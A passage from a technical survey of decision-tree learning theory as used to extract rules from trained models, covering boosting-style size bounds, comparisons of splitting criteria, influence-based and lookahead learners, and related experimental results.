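Blanc and colleagues give a short proof of the Gini bound. While the fidelity error is above ε, the drops in potential available from splitting each leaf add up to at least 16γ²ε², with γ as defined above. In a tree with t leaves, splitting the best leaf therefore lowers the potential by at least 16γ²ε²/t. By the time the tree has t leaves, the total drop is at least about 16γ²ε² ln t, and it cannot exceed the starting potential, which is at most 1. TopDown therefore needs at most about e^(1/(16γ²ε²)) splits to bring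 the error down to ε.

These are upper bounds, and Kearns and Mansour had no matching lower bounds for Gini or entropy, so the results do not prove that CART needs larger trees than C4.5. They thought the differences were probably real, because the differences follow from how the criteria curve near q = 0 and q = 1, where most leaves of an accurate tree lie.

Their theorem also covers learners that estimate w and q from random examples. The number of examples they need is polynomial in t, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Labels are easy to obtain in rule extraction, so the size of the tree is the more serious problem. The analysis assumes two possible outputs, but *On the boosting ability of top-down decision tree learning algorithm* (2016) applies similar reasoning to a tree learner for problems with many classes.

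### The price of using a tree

All three bounds are exponential in 1/γ, and a better splitting criterion cannot change that. Kearns and Mansour show this with the majority function, which outputs 1 when more than half of its n features are true. Let n be odd. On any input, at least (n + 1)/2 features agree with the output, so the features' average probability of agreeing with the output is at least 1/2 + 1/(2n) on every distribution. Some feature does at least as well as this average, so the assumption holds with γ = 1/(2n).

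A tree that computes the majority of 51 features exactly needs about 5 × 10^14 leaves, because each path has to continue until 26 features have the same value. A tree with 75 per cent fidelity would still need some 34 million leaves. With uniform inputs, a prediction based on half of the features is wrong about a quarter of the time, so a typical path has to test about half of them. The tree's size is exponential in n, and so in 1/γ, however the learner chooses its tests.

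An argument based on Yoav Freund's work shows that the dependence on ε is unavoidable too. Suppose the only available test is right with probability 1/2 + γ, independently each time the tree uses it. The best strategy is to repeat the test and take a majority vote. Reaching error ε takes on the order of log(1/ε)/γ² repetitions on each path, so the tree needs (1/ε)^(c/γ²) nodes for some constant c. The bound for 2√(q(1 − q)) has this form, so it is the best possible for trees apart from the constant. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the vote takes nearly 70 repetitions, and a complete tree of that depth has on the order of 10^20 leaves.

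AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm by Freund and Schapire, avoids this cost because its output is a weighted vote. In each round it adds one test to the vote, then gives more weight to the inputs that the test got wrong. It needs

ln(1/ε)/(2γ²)

rounds, or 150 for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The contrast with trees is clearest if TopDown splits every leaf at once, adding a full level at a time. With the third criterion, each level multiplies the potential by at most √(1 − 4γ²). The standard bound on AdaBoost's error shrinks by exactly the same factor in each round. But a round of AdaBoost adds one test, while a new level doubles the number of leaves.

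Trees grow so quickly because inputs sent down different branches never reach the same node again. In *Boosting Using Branching Programs*, McAllester and Mansour merge nodes when the source model outputs 1 on similar fractions of the inputs that reach them. This produces a branching program, a flowchart in which several branches can lead to the same node. Under the weak-hypothesis assumption, its error on the training examples falls exponentially in the square root of its size, whereas the error bound for a tree falls only polynomially. A branching program can compute the majority of 51 features with 676 nodes because it only has to track how many features have been true and how many false so far.

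Richer tests can also help. With m-of-n tests, a single node, 26-of-51, computes majority, and the advantage rises to its maximum of 1/2. Kearns and Mansour describe the choice of F as a trade-off, because more powerful tests make smaller trees possible but take longer to search.

### The bounds with realistic numbers

The next table gives the depth that guarantees a given fidelity when the extractor grows full levels with the third criterion. The calculation uses the factor √(1 − 4γ²) and bounds the fidelity error by half the potential, which together give far smaller trees than Kearns and Mansour's stated constants do.

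| Advantage γ | Depth for 95% fidelity | Leaves | Depth for 99% fidelity | Leaves | AdaBoost rounds for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 32 | 8 | 256 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 2,048 | 18 | 262,144 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 45 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 113 | 1.0 × 10^34 | 192 | 6.3 × 10^57 | 150 |

Only the trees in the first row are small enough for a person to read. A complete tree of depth five has 31 internal nodes, the limit in Craven's main experiments. To guarantee 95 per cent fidelity at that size, every leaf would need a test that is right about 89 per cent of the time on balanced inputs. If the advantage were only 0.1, the guaranteed fidelity would be about 55 per cent, barely better than chance.

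The other versions of the bound are even looser. With the constant in Kearns and Mansour's theorem, even γ = 0.4 gives about 10^260 splits for 95 per cent fidelity. The Gini bound e^(1/(16γ²ε²)) is about 10^1086 for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. With n Boolean features, a tree that tests every feature on every path has 2^n leaves and perfect fidelity, so any bound above 2^n leaves is uninformative.

Such a bound can be far larger than the number of leaves a tree needs. For Craven's network, the worst-case advantage is 0.1, for which the table gives 10^34 leaves, but TopDown matches the network with seven. The tests it chose in that run had advantages between 0.25 and 0.5. The worst-case value arises only on distributions that did not occur during the run.

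Kearns uses the same distinction to explain why AdaBoost and C4.5 do about equally well on real problems, even though the bounds suggest that AdaBoost should vastly outperform C4.5. AdaBoost keeps shifting weight to the inputs that its tests get wrong, where the remaining tests may have very little advantage. C4.5 only divides the inputs into regions, and he reports that its tests keep a larger advantage within them. The advantage can depend heavily on the distribution. For the majority of 51 features, a single feature has an advantage of 0.056 on uniform inputs, but only about 0.01 on the worst distribution.

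γ is therefore useful mainly for explanation. Nobody knows the advantage of the tests at each leaf before the run starts. An extractor can measure it as the tree grows, but by then it can also measure the tree's fidelity directly.

### Where the assumption is known to hold

*Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) points out that the guarantee is conditional, because it assumes that weak hypotheses exist. Kearns and Mansour argue that looking for a milder condition would gain little, because the assumption holds on the balanced leaf distributions if and only if TopDown reduces the error quickly.

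For some source models, the assumption follows from other properties. Blanc and colleagues consider monotone models that match a tree with s leaves. If the features are independent, every leaf that is not already pure has a feature with an advantage of at least 1/(2 log₂ s). They write 1/log s because their measure of advantage, a covariance ratio, is twice γ. For s = 16, the advantage is at least 1/8. Even with this proven advantage, the resulting bound is too loose to be of practical use. Growing full levels with the third criterion guarantees 95 per cent fidelity at a depth of 72, or about 5 × 10^21 leaves, although a 16-leaf tree matches the model.

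*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) does not need the weak-hypothesis assumption. Its greedy learner scores features by influence, so it can handle the two-feature model that C4.5 fails on. If the features are independent and the source model matches a tree with maximum depth D and average depth Δ, the learner's tree has at most (e/ε)^(ΔD) leaves. For a complete 16-leaf target and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 6 × 10^27 leaves, which is also far too large to guarantee a readable tree.

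Blanc and colleagues also consider a learner whose inputs come from a slightly wrong distribution, as happens when an extractor generates artificial inputs. If the assumption holds for the real distribution D, greedy growing still reaches an error of ε on D as long as the total variation distance between D and the learner's distribution is at most a constant times εγ. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, εγ is 0.005, and an estimate that treats features separately, like TREPAN's, will often be much further from D than that.

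They prove that greedy learners cannot tolerate much more noise than this in general. In their example, a small share of corrupted examples exactly cancels the relationship between each useful feature and the output, so no test yields any gain and the learner may grow an exponentially large tree of useless tests. But those examples have wrong labels, which cannot happen in rule extraction because the source model labels every input. Unrealistic inputs with correct labels may do less harm, though the proof does not show this.

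### TREPAN as a boosting algorithm

Craven found this analysis attractive for rule extraction because it covers continuous features as well as discrete ones and does not require the source model to belong to a class chosen in advance. He concluded that Kearns and Mansour's argument can show that TREPAN is a boosting algorithm, though he did not write out the proof.

TREPAN fits the argument closely. Kearns and Mansour's proof for entropy relies on splitting a leaf with a large value of w · min(q, 1 − q), and TREPAN ranks leaves by the same quantity. It also scores tests by information gain, the reduction in entropy, and its m-of-n search should do at least as well as the best single-feature test. A full proof would have to address TREPAN's ban on using a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path, which could exclude the test that the assumption provides. It would also have to account for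 TREPAN's estimated input distribution.

Craven concluded that this analysis "fails to establish that Trepan will efficiently learn the concept" represented by a network, even when a finite tree can express it. An efficient boosting algorithm would need a running time polynomial in 1/γ, and the majority function rules that out for any learner that builds trees from single-feature tests. TREPAN's m-of-n tests remove that obstacle, but nobody has shown that they give a large enough advantage on the functions that trained networks compute.

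## A splitting criterion derived from the proof

Kearns and Mansour's bound on tree size is smaller when the learner scores splits by 2√(q(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of a leaf's inputs with output 1, than when it uses entropy. An upper bound does not show which criterion grows smaller trees in practice, and earlier studies had generally found that the choice made little difference. Dietterich and colleagues therefore added the new criterion to C4.5 and compared it with entropy on the same data.

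### When the criteria disagree

The two criteria often lead to the same test. On Craven's five-feature network with uniform inputs, TopDown makes the same splits in the same order under either criterion, apart from ties. They can disagree when one test separates the outputs fairly well on both sides and another isolates a smaller group whose outputs are all the same. Suppose that 1,000 inputs reach a leaf and the source model outputs 1 on half of them. Test A sends 500 inputs each way, with 400 that have output 1 on one side and 100 on the other. Test B sends 200 inputs one way, all with output 0, and 800 the other way, of which 500 have output 1.

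| Value after the split (lower is better) | Test A | Test B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.640 | 0.750 | A |
| Entropy | 0.722 | 0.764 | A |
| 2√(q(1 − q)) | 0.800 | 0.775 | B |
| Fidelity error | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |

After test B, 200 inputs need no further tests. But if the tree stops there, its fidelity at this leaf is 70 per cent instead of 80. The new criterion may therefore work better for trees that grow until their leaves are nearly pure than for trees with a tight size limit.

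### The experiment with C4.5

C4.5 normally scores a test by its gain ratio, which divides the information gain by a measure of how finely the test divides the inputs. Dietterich and colleagues used plain information gain for the entropy version, so that the two versions differed only in the function they applied to q. They also turned off a penalty on continuous features with many values. Their program handled only two classes, so on problems with more, they picked a class that was hard to separate from all the others and had the program separate it.

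For each of nine problems, they trained both versions on several separate training sets and tested all the trees on one shared test set. There were 38 training sets in total. The reported statistics imply eight for letter recognition, two for Pima and four for each of the others. They grew every tree until all its leaves were pure. The table gives tree sizes before pruning and error rates after pruning. A positive interval for the difference in error favours the new criterion.

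| Problem | Error, new (%) | Error, entropy (%) | 95% interval for the difference | Size, new | Size, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition ("H") | 2.52 | 2.63 | −0.02 to 0.25 | 118.75 | 122.00 |
| ISOLET, spoken letters ("E") | 3.53 | 3.61 | −0.31 to 0.48 | 26.50 | 34.50 |
| ISOLET, spoken letters ("P") | 3.26 | 3.62 | −0.03 to 0.80 | 29.00 | 37.50 |
| Annealing | 3.78 | 3.94 | −0.20 to 0.61 | 23.50 | 32.50 |
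| Chess endgames | 1.69 | 1.83 | −0.07 to 0.37 | 49.75 | 52.50 |
| Segmentation | 3.21 | 4.06 | 0.38 to 1.39 | 21.00 | 22.00 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 28.91 | 30.66 | −2.40 to 5.87 | 98.00 | 95.00 |
| Shuttle | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 20.00 | 25.00 |
| Satellite | 9.53 | 9.14 | −1.36 to −0.05 | 104.50 | 112.00 |

The new criterion gave smaller trees on eight of the nine problems. The average reduction across all nine was about 12 per cent, though on five the sizes differed by less than 7 per cent. Only the two ISOLET differences were statistically significant on their own. With four training sets, a test can easily miss a real difference, and even the 28 per cent reduction on Annealing was not significant. Dietterich and colleagues pooled all 38 trials and obtained p < 0.0002. Pooling treats repeated trials on one problem as separate evidence, but a test on just the nine average differences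 still gives p ≈ 0.009.

The evidence on error is weaker. The new criterion had lower error on eight problems, which gives p = 0.039 in a sign test, which counts only wins and losses. It was significantly better on Segmentation and Shuttle but significantly worse on Satellite. The two error rates differed by less than 0.4 percentage points on seven problems.

These effects are tiny compared with the gap between the bounds. The bound for entropy has an extra factor of log(1/ε) in its exponent. If both bounds were close to the true sizes, the entropy trees would be many times larger, but the largest ratio in the experiment was 1.4.

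The trees were also trained on the original labels, not on the outputs of a neural network. An extractor can label thousands of inputs at each node, which would let it estimate q accurately near 0 and 1, where the criteria differ most. But it usually stops after a few dozen nodes, when many leaves are still mixed. Dietterich and colleagues did not report the sizes of the pruned trees, which are the ones a person would read.

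### How the advantage changes during a run

With the same advantage γ, AdaBoost's bound is far better than the bound for trees. But when Freund and Schapire compared AdaBoost with C4.5 on 27 problems, their error rates differed by no more than a few percentage points on most. AdaBoost was clearly better on many and considerably worse on a couple.

To check whether C4.5's tests keep a larger advantage, Dietterich and colleagues measured the advantage of every test each algorithm chose. They called the resulting list the algorithm's advantage sequence. For trees, they measured advantage on the balanced distribution at each leaf.

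The measurements covered the Pima data, a set of Australian credit decisions, and an artificial problem with 500 examples in each training set. TopDown ran until it made no errors on the training data, and AdaBoost then ran for the same number of rounds. All figures are averages over 20 trials.

| Problem | TopDown test error (%) | AdaBoost test error (%) | AdaBoost training error (%) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
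| Australian credit | 19.5 | 15.0 | 9.9 | 74 |
| Pima | 29.6 | 23.7 | 18.0 | 144 |
| Artificial decision list | 9.1 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 218 |

TopDown fitted the training data faster on all three problems, but AdaBoost predicted new cases better on the two real ones. AdaBoost's advantage fell below 0.05 within 40 rounds on every problem, while TopDown's was lowest at the start and then rose or stayed roughly level.

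AdaBoost's decline follows from how it reweights the inputs. If a test has error e under the current weights, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every correctly classified input by e/(1 − e). Their total weight falls from 1 − e to e, which equals the total weight of the misclassified inputs. The test is therefore no better than chance under the new weights, and AdaBoost must find a different test that predicts what the earlier ones missed.

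Some of TopDown's rise may be due to chance. In a node with few examples, one of the many tests is likely to fit the labels by luck. Dietterich and colleagues checked for this on the artificial problem and still found many large advantages at nodes that held at least 2 per cent of the training data. They took this to mean at least 100 examples, but 2 per cent of a training set of 500 is only ten. With ten examples, five with each label, and fifty irrelevant yes/no features, the chance is over 99 per cent that some feature or its negation matches at least eight labels and so appears to have an advantage of at least 0.3. An extractor that draws thousands of inputs at every node would largely avoid this problem.

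Even so, the measurements show why the two bounds should not use the same value of γ. With γ = 0.05, AdaBoost's bound requires about 600 rounds to reach 95 per cent fidelity. If every test in a tree has an advantage of 0.4, the corresponding calculation for trees requires only 31 splits.

A constant γ also makes the bound for a single tree too pessimistic. Consider a tree with four full levels whose tests have advantages of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the top level down. With the new criterion, the potential falls to at most

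0.980 × 0.917 × 0.800 × 0.600 ≈ 0.43

of its starting value. Using the lowest advantage for all four levels gives 0.92.

The weak-hypothesis assumption is most likely to fail near the root of a tree, as it does for the exclusive-or of two features. An extractor can check the assumption at the root with a large sample before it grows the tree.

### Tests with several outcomes and shared nodes

A test on a feature with several values can split a leaf into more than two branches. It uses more of the size limit than a yes/no test does, so it should have to produce a larger gain. Mansour and McAllester proved in *Boosting with Multi-Way Branching in Decision Trees* that the required gain needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of branches. An eight-way test therefore needs much less than seven times the gain of a yes/no test, even though it adds seven leaves instead of one.

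The reason is that an eight-way test replaces seven binary splits, and each successive binary split has a smaller guaranteed effect. Suppose that some binary test always removes at least a fraction κ of a leaf's potential. Growing the leaf into k leaves then reduces its potential to at most a fraction

e(k) = (1 − κ)(1 − κ/2) … (1 − κ/(k − 1))

of its original value. A k-way test therefore only has to remove a fraction 1 − e(k) to do as well. For κ = 0.02, which corresponds to an advantage of about 0.1, an eight-way test has to remove 5.1 per cent of the potential, not 14 per cent. C4.5's gain ratio makes a similar trade-off. For a test with k equally likely branches, it divides the gain by log₂ k.

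However, the theorem is of little use for small trees. If the finished tree will have s leaves, the algorithm may use a k-way test with k above 2 only while the tree has fewer than κ · s · e(k)/(2k) leaves. With κ = 0.02, s must be more than 300 to allow even a single three-way test at the root. With κ = 0.4, s must be at least 32.

The branching programs of McAllester and Mansour use fewer nodes by merging them. After splitting a whole level, their algorithm sorts the new nodes into intervals by their value of q and merges the nodes in each interval into one. Merging nodes with different values of q reverses some of the fall in potential, but the intervals are narrow enough to preserve at least half of the guaranteed fall. The number of intervals grows only with the logarithm of 1/potential, so the levels stay small. For an advantage of 0.1 and 95 per cent fidelity, the main term of their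 bound is about 120,000 nodes, compared with 10^34 leaves for a tree grown in full levels.

Such a program would be hard to read even if it were much smaller, because inputs can reach a merged node by unrelated paths, and a single if-then rule may not describe them all. McAllester and Mansour ran no experiments and cautioned against relying on the theoretical comparison with trees.

### How close greedy trees come to the best trees

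Kearns and Mansour's bounds are too loose for trees of practical size. *On the Optimality of Trees Generated by ID3* (Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach, 2019) therefore compares TopDown's tree with the best tree that has the same number of internal nodes. The analysis uses entropy and assumes that TopDown is given exact probabilities, which an extractor can approximate with large samples.

TopDown is optimal at every tree size when the target is an AND of several features and the features are independent. It first tests the feature that is least often true. For example, suppose the output is 1 only when three features are all true, and they are true with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. After two splits, TopDown has tested the first two features and errs on 1 per cent of inputs. A tree that tests either of the other pairs errs on at least 9 per cent.

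Brutzkus and colleagues also prove that TopDown is optimal for an OR of two ANDs that share no features, if all inputs are equally likely. For example, given "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4 and x5" and five splits, TopDown tests x1 and x2, then tests the other three features where x1 is false. This tree misclassifies 3.1 per cent of inputs.

BestFirst, a learner with a version in the WEKA software, ignores how many inputs reach a leaf when it chooses which leaf to split. It may therefore put those last three tests where x1 is true and x2 is false. Only half as many inputs arrive there, and the error is 6.25 per cent. TREPAN accounts for the number of inputs, so its choice of leaves is closer to TopDown's.

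For ORs of more ANDs, Brutzkus and colleagues computed the best trees by dynamic programming and compared them with TopDown's at every size from 1 to 100 internal nodes. With uniform inputs, they tested formulas with up to eight ANDs of up to eight features each. The average gap in error over the 100 sizes was typically about 1 percentage point and always below 1.8. When features were independent but not equally likely to be true or false, the average gap was up to 4 points on smaller formulas.

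A small gap means little for some of these targets. An OR of eight ANDs, each of eight features, outputs 1 on only 3.1 per cent of uniform inputs, so even a one-leaf tree is within 3.1 points of the best. No formula uses a feature more than once, and all the features are independent. Real inputs often have dependent features, and a trained network need not compute anything like these formulas. The results make it more plausible that greedy growing loses little fidelity on simple models, but they do not settle the question for networks such as Craven's.

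### Later comparisons of splitting criteria

Dietterich and colleagues left open how to extend the new criterion to more than two classes. Balcan and Sharma (2024), in *Learning accurate and interpretable decision trees*, study a family of criteria that includes one natural extension. If the classes have frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

(√p₁ + √p₂ + …)² − 1,

which equals 2√(q(1 − q)) when there are two classes. The family has two adjustable parameters, α and β, and also includes Gini and, as a limiting case, entropy.

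Balcan and Sharma tested the criteria on four small data sets, using unpruned trees of depth at most five. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Data set | Gini | Entropy | Kearns and Mansour's criterion | Best α and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 92.99 ± 1.53 | 93.33 ± 1.07 | 94.67 ± 2.70 | 96.00 ± 1.85 |
| Banknote | 97.01 ± 0.59 | 97.30 ± 1.62 | 97.00 ± 1.79 | 98.32 ± 0.52 |
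| Breast cancer | 92.92 ± 1.29 | 93.01 ± 1.05 | 93.27 ± 1.16 | 94.69 ± 0.77 |
| Wine | 89.14 ± 3.18 | 92.57 ± 2.38 | 93.71 ± 2.26 | 96.57 ± 1.88 |

Of the three standard criteria, Kearns and Mansour's has the highest average accuracy on three of the four data sets, but the intervals overlap on all four. Tuning α and β helped more, but Balcan and Sharma seem to have picked the best values by their accuracy on the test data, which would exaggerate the benefit. Wang, Song and Xia (2015), in *Unifying the Split Criteria of Decision Trees Using Tsallis Entropy*, had already reported significant gains from tuning a similar one-parameter family.

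They also bound how many data sets from the same domain are enough to tune the criterion reliably. This number grows slightly faster than linearly with the size of the tree. An extractor could create such data sets by labelling fresh samples with the source model, then tune the criterion for fidelity.

*CART-ELC* (2025) grows trees whose tests can combine several features. On five of six data sets, the accuracy of trees grown with Gini and with information gain differed by at most 0.5 percentage points. On the sixth, housing, Gini was 1.7 points more accurate, but its trees were twice as large. The comparison did not include Kearns and Mansour's criterion.

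No published work appears to compare that criterion with entropy on trees extracted from a model. Research on extraction has mostly changed other parts of the method. *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks* (2002) replaced TREPAN's m-of-n tests with ordinary C4.5-style tests and added a pruning method that looks for the simplest tree with the highest fidelity. The main change in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) was to generate new inputs while the tree grew, and its trees had higher fidelity than CART's at every size tested. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compared four algorithms that put a small additive model in each leaf instead of a single answer.

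The missing experiment would be easy to run. One could label a set of inputs with a source model, grow a tree on them with each criterion, and compare the trees' fidelity to the model at every size up to about 30 nodes. The difference would probably be small, judging by the results on ordinary data.

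## Choosing splits by querying the model and looking ahead

A better splitting criterion cannot help a greedy learner when every test scores the same. This happens with exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is true. Suppose a source model with 50 Boolean features computes x1 XOR x2, and all inputs are equally likely. The model outputs 1 on half of the inputs, and splitting on any single feature leaves that fraction at one half in both branches. Gini, entropy and 2√(q(1 − q)) depend only on these fractions, so all three give every test a gain of zero.

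The learner then has to guess. If it tests x1 or x2, testing the other next separates the outputs perfectly. Any other test leaves the same problem on both branches. A learner that breaks ties at random needs about 3.7 × 10^12 leaves on average to match the model, when four would be enough.

With membership queries, the extractor can find both features immediately by measuring each feature's influence. Here x1 and x2 have influence 1 and the other 48 features have influence 0, so it only needs to run the model on one random input and the 50 versions of it with a single feature flipped. Most models have influences between these extremes, which take more queries to measure. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,521 random inputs are enough to estimate all 50 influences to within 0.05 with δ = 0.05. This takes about 77,600 runs of the model.

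### Splitting on the most influential feature

Blanc, Lange and Tan study a greedy learner based on this idea in *Top-down induction of decision trees*. At every leaf, it finds the feature with the greatest influence, measured over the inputs that reach the leaf. The leaf's score is that influence times the probability of reaching the leaf, which is 2^(−depth) for uniform inputs. The learner splits the highest-scoring leaf on its chosen feature and repeats until the tree's error is at most ε.

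To bound the size of the tree, they add up the influences of all features at each leaf, then average these totals over the leaves, weighting each leaf by the probability of reaching it. This average, called the tree's cost, is never less than the tree's fidelity error. A split lowers the cost by exactly the leaf's score, because it removes the tested feature's influence and does not change the average influence of any other feature. On Craven's five-feature network, the influences are 1/2 for x1, 1/4 each for x2, x3 and x5, and 0 for x4, so the cost starts at 1.25. Six splits lower it to 0.75, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, producing the seven-leaf tree.

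The learner cannot run out of useful splits if the model matches some tree with s leaves. An inequality by O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio guarantees such a model a feature with influence of at least 4p(1 − p)/log₂ s, where p is the fraction of inputs with output 1. If the current tree has t leaves and an error above ε, some leaf contributes more than ε/t to the error, so the best score is at least ε/(t log₂ s). The cost starts at no more than log₂ s. Adding up the guaranteed falls, as in Kearns and Mansour's proof, gives a bound of s^O((log s)/ε) leaves. While the cost is high, each fall is also proportional to the cost itself, and using this improves the bound to

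s^O(log(s/ε) · log(1/ε)).

This bound does not depend on the number of features n, whereas Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm can return a tree with n^O(log s) leaves. For a fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in n if s is at most about 2^√(log n). The learner needs only a mild form of membership query, since it compares random inputs with versions that differ in one feature.

The bound is still useless for trees a person could read. With s = 16 and ε = 0.05, the proof gives a bound of about 10^53 leaves, while a complete tree over 50 features has only 10^15.

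### What misleads the influence criterion

The most influential feature can be a poor first test. Blanc, Lange and Tan show this with a model built in levels, each with its own three features, a, b and y. If a or b is true, the model outputs y. Otherwise it moves to the next level. If a and b are false at every level, it outputs one further feature.

At the top level, y has influence 3/4, while a and b have influence 1/4 each. A small tree tests a and b first and continues to the next level in only one place. The influence learner tests y first, so its tree repeats the tests on a and b, and everything below them, on both branches. With h levels, the small tree has 4h + 2 leaves and the learner's tree has 6 × 2^h − 4, which for ten levels gives 42 and 6,140 leaves.

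This example is a problem only for an extractor that must match the model exactly. Three quarters of the inputs that reach each level stop there, so the lower levels hardly affect fidelity. On the ten-level model, the learner reaches 96.9 per cent fidelity with eight leaves.

To get a lower bound that allows errors, Blanc, Lange and Tan make it rare for an input to stop at a level. They replace the condition "a or b" with "at most one of ℓ features is true", and replace y with the parity of k features. Most inputs now pass through every level and reach a final function, which outputs 1 on about half of them. Each feature of this function has very little influence. The parity features matter on few inputs, but on those inputs changing any one of them changes the output, so they have more influence than the features of the final function.

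The learner therefore tests all k parity features of every level before it tests anything in the final function. Each path then has at least kh tests, and the number of leaves needed to classify enough inputs correctly is roughly proportional to 2^(kh). The small tree checks each level's condition first and tests the parity features only where the condition holds. With suitable values of ℓ, k and h, the learner's tree has s^Ω̃(log s) leaves, where Ω̃ omits logarithmic factors. The result holds for every constant error below one half, so even 60 per cent fidelity can require a tree larger than any polynomial in s.

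The bounds are better for monotone models. If such a model matches a tree with s leaves, its influences add up to at most √(log₂ s) instead of log₂ s. The cost therefore starts lower, and the upper bound becomes s^O(√(log s)/ε). The lower bound is s^Ω̃((log s)^(1/4)), which is still more than polynomial and disproved a conjecture that greedy trees for monotone functions would have polynomial size. The lower bound also applies to C4.5 and CART, because on a monotone model with uniform inputs, the most influential feature also has the largest gain under any standard criterion.

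### Scoring features by the groups they belong to

The influence learner's guarantee assumes that some small tree matches the model exactly. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) removes that assumption and gives a learner that needs no queries, only labelled inputs drawn uniformly at random.

Write true and false as +1 and −1, for the output as well as the features. The correlation of the output with a set S of features is the average, over all inputs, of the output times the product of the features in S. The score of a feature is the sum of

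(1 − δ)^|S| × (correlation with S)²

over all sets S that contain the feature and have at most d members. Here δ is a noise rate between 0 and 1, not the failure probability. For uniform inputs, the standard criteria rank features by their individual correlations alone. In the XOR model these are all zero, but the output's correlation with the pair {x1, x2} is 1 or −1. Both features therefore score (1 − δ)² and all the others score 0.

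Without the factor (1 − δ)^|S| and the limit d, the score would equal the feature's influence. The factor gives large sets less weight. This helps when a model matches a small tree on most inputs but behaves erratically on the rest, because erratic behaviour can give many features influence through correlations with large sets.

The proof tracks the model's noise sensitivity, which is the probability that its output changes when each feature of a random input is redrawn with probability δ. Each split lowers the average noise sensitivity at the leaves by an amount proportional to the tested feature's score, with no limit on the size of the sets. For the XOR model with δ = 0.1, this average starts at 0.095, falls to 0.05 after the test on x1 and reaches zero after the tests on x2.

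For any source model, the learner returns a tree with s^Õ((log s)²/ε²) leaves and error at most O(opt_s) + ε, where opt_s is the error of the best tree with s leaves. Following the proof as written gives a constant of about 104 in O(opt_s), so the theorem guarantees better-than-chance performance only if the best tree with s leaves has a fidelity above 99.5 per cent.

The scores also take a lot of computation. The theorem sets δ to ε/log s and d to ln(1/ε)/δ, which for s = 16 and ε = 0.05 allows sets of up to 240 features. With 50 features, each score therefore covers all 2^49 sets that contain its feature. A learner could consider only the 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, but it would have no guarantee and could miss an XOR of four features.

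An extractor can avoid the sum by using queries. It draws a random input and a noisy copy, sets the chosen feature to true and to false in each, and runs the model on all four inputs. It records +1 if the output changes in the same direction for the input and its copy, −1 if it changes in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values, times 1 − δ, is the score with no limit on set size. Since progress in the proof is measured by that unlimited score, the guarantee should still hold, with a running time polynomial in n and the size of the tree. Blanc and colleagues consider only learners that use random examples, and their paper contains no experiments.

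### Trying several features at each node

A learner can also keep the ordinary criterion and commit to its choices later. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning*, propose an algorithm called Top-k. It takes a set of labelled examples and a depth limit h:

1. If h = 0 or all the examples have the same label, return the best single answer.
2. Otherwise, find the k features with the highest scores.
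3. For each of these features, split the examples and run Top-k on both halves with the limit h − 1.
4. Return whichever of the k resulting trees is most accurate on the examples.

With k = 1, the algorithm is an ordinary greedy learner. With k equal to the number of features, it finds the most accurate tree of depth h. For m examples and n features, the running time is O((2k)^h · mn). At depth five, (2k)^h is 32 for k = 1, about 1,000 for k = 2, about a million for k = 8, and 10^10 for a search over all features when there are 50. Storing the results of repeated subproblems and skipping branches that cannot lead to a better tree make the search much faster in practice.

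Top-k always returns the most accurate tree in its search space, so raising k cannot reduce accuracy on the examples. For every k, Blanc and colleagues construct a distribution on which Top-(k + 1) is almost perfectly accurate while Top-k does little better than chance at the same depth. In their example, the label is usually the parity of h features, but occasionally it copies one of k decoy features. The decoys correlate slightly with the label and the parity features do not, so the decoys fill all k places in Top-k's list. Top-(k + 1) can also consider one parity feature at every node, which is enough to find the right tree. A similar gap in accuracy exists for monotone distributions.

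By the same reasoning, Top-k does not reliably solve the XOR problem. On the 50-feature model, it is certain to consider x1 or x2 at the root only if k is at least 49. With k = 8, random tie-breaking and a depth limit of two, it finds the four-leaf tree about 30 per cent of the time.

Blanc and colleagues tested Top-k on about twenty public data sets, most of which had 50 to 300 features after conversion to yes/no form. Accuracy on new cases generally rose with k, and on the nursery data set, Top-8 and Top-16 came close to the optimal tree. Top-k also handled larger problems than two exact solvers, MurTree and GOSDT. On credit data with 1,000 examples, neither solver could build a tree of depth five from 300 features within ten minutes, while Top-16 finished with all 1,407 features.

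On three data sets, covering bankruptcy, credit cards and the stability of electrical grids, the ordinary greedy tree predicted new cases better than Top-k. Blanc and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because even the greedy tree got worse beyond depth three on these data. Overfitting should be less of a problem in extraction, where the source model can label more inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality and the earlier count of possible trees, about 36,900 labelled inputs are enough to estimate the fidelity of every tree with up to 32 leaves and 50 Boolean features to within five points, with δ = 0.05. The extractor then cannot overfit by more than five points, however thoroughly it searches.

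### Searching hard only near the root

Top-k considers the same number of features at every node. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) argue that this wastes effort near the leaves, where greedy choices do little harm. They checked this on six data sets by listing all trees whose performance was close to the best possible. In these trees, the share of tests that a greedy learner would also have chosen generally rose with depth. Dietterich and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern, since the advantage of TopDown's tests was lowest at the start of each run.

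Their algorithm, SPLIT, minimises the error on the examples plus a penalty λ for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to improve accuracy by more than one percentage point. SPLIT has a depth limit d and a smaller lookahead depth, and it works in two stages:

1. It searches all combinations of tests down to the lookahead depth and judges each one by the result of completing the tree greedily.
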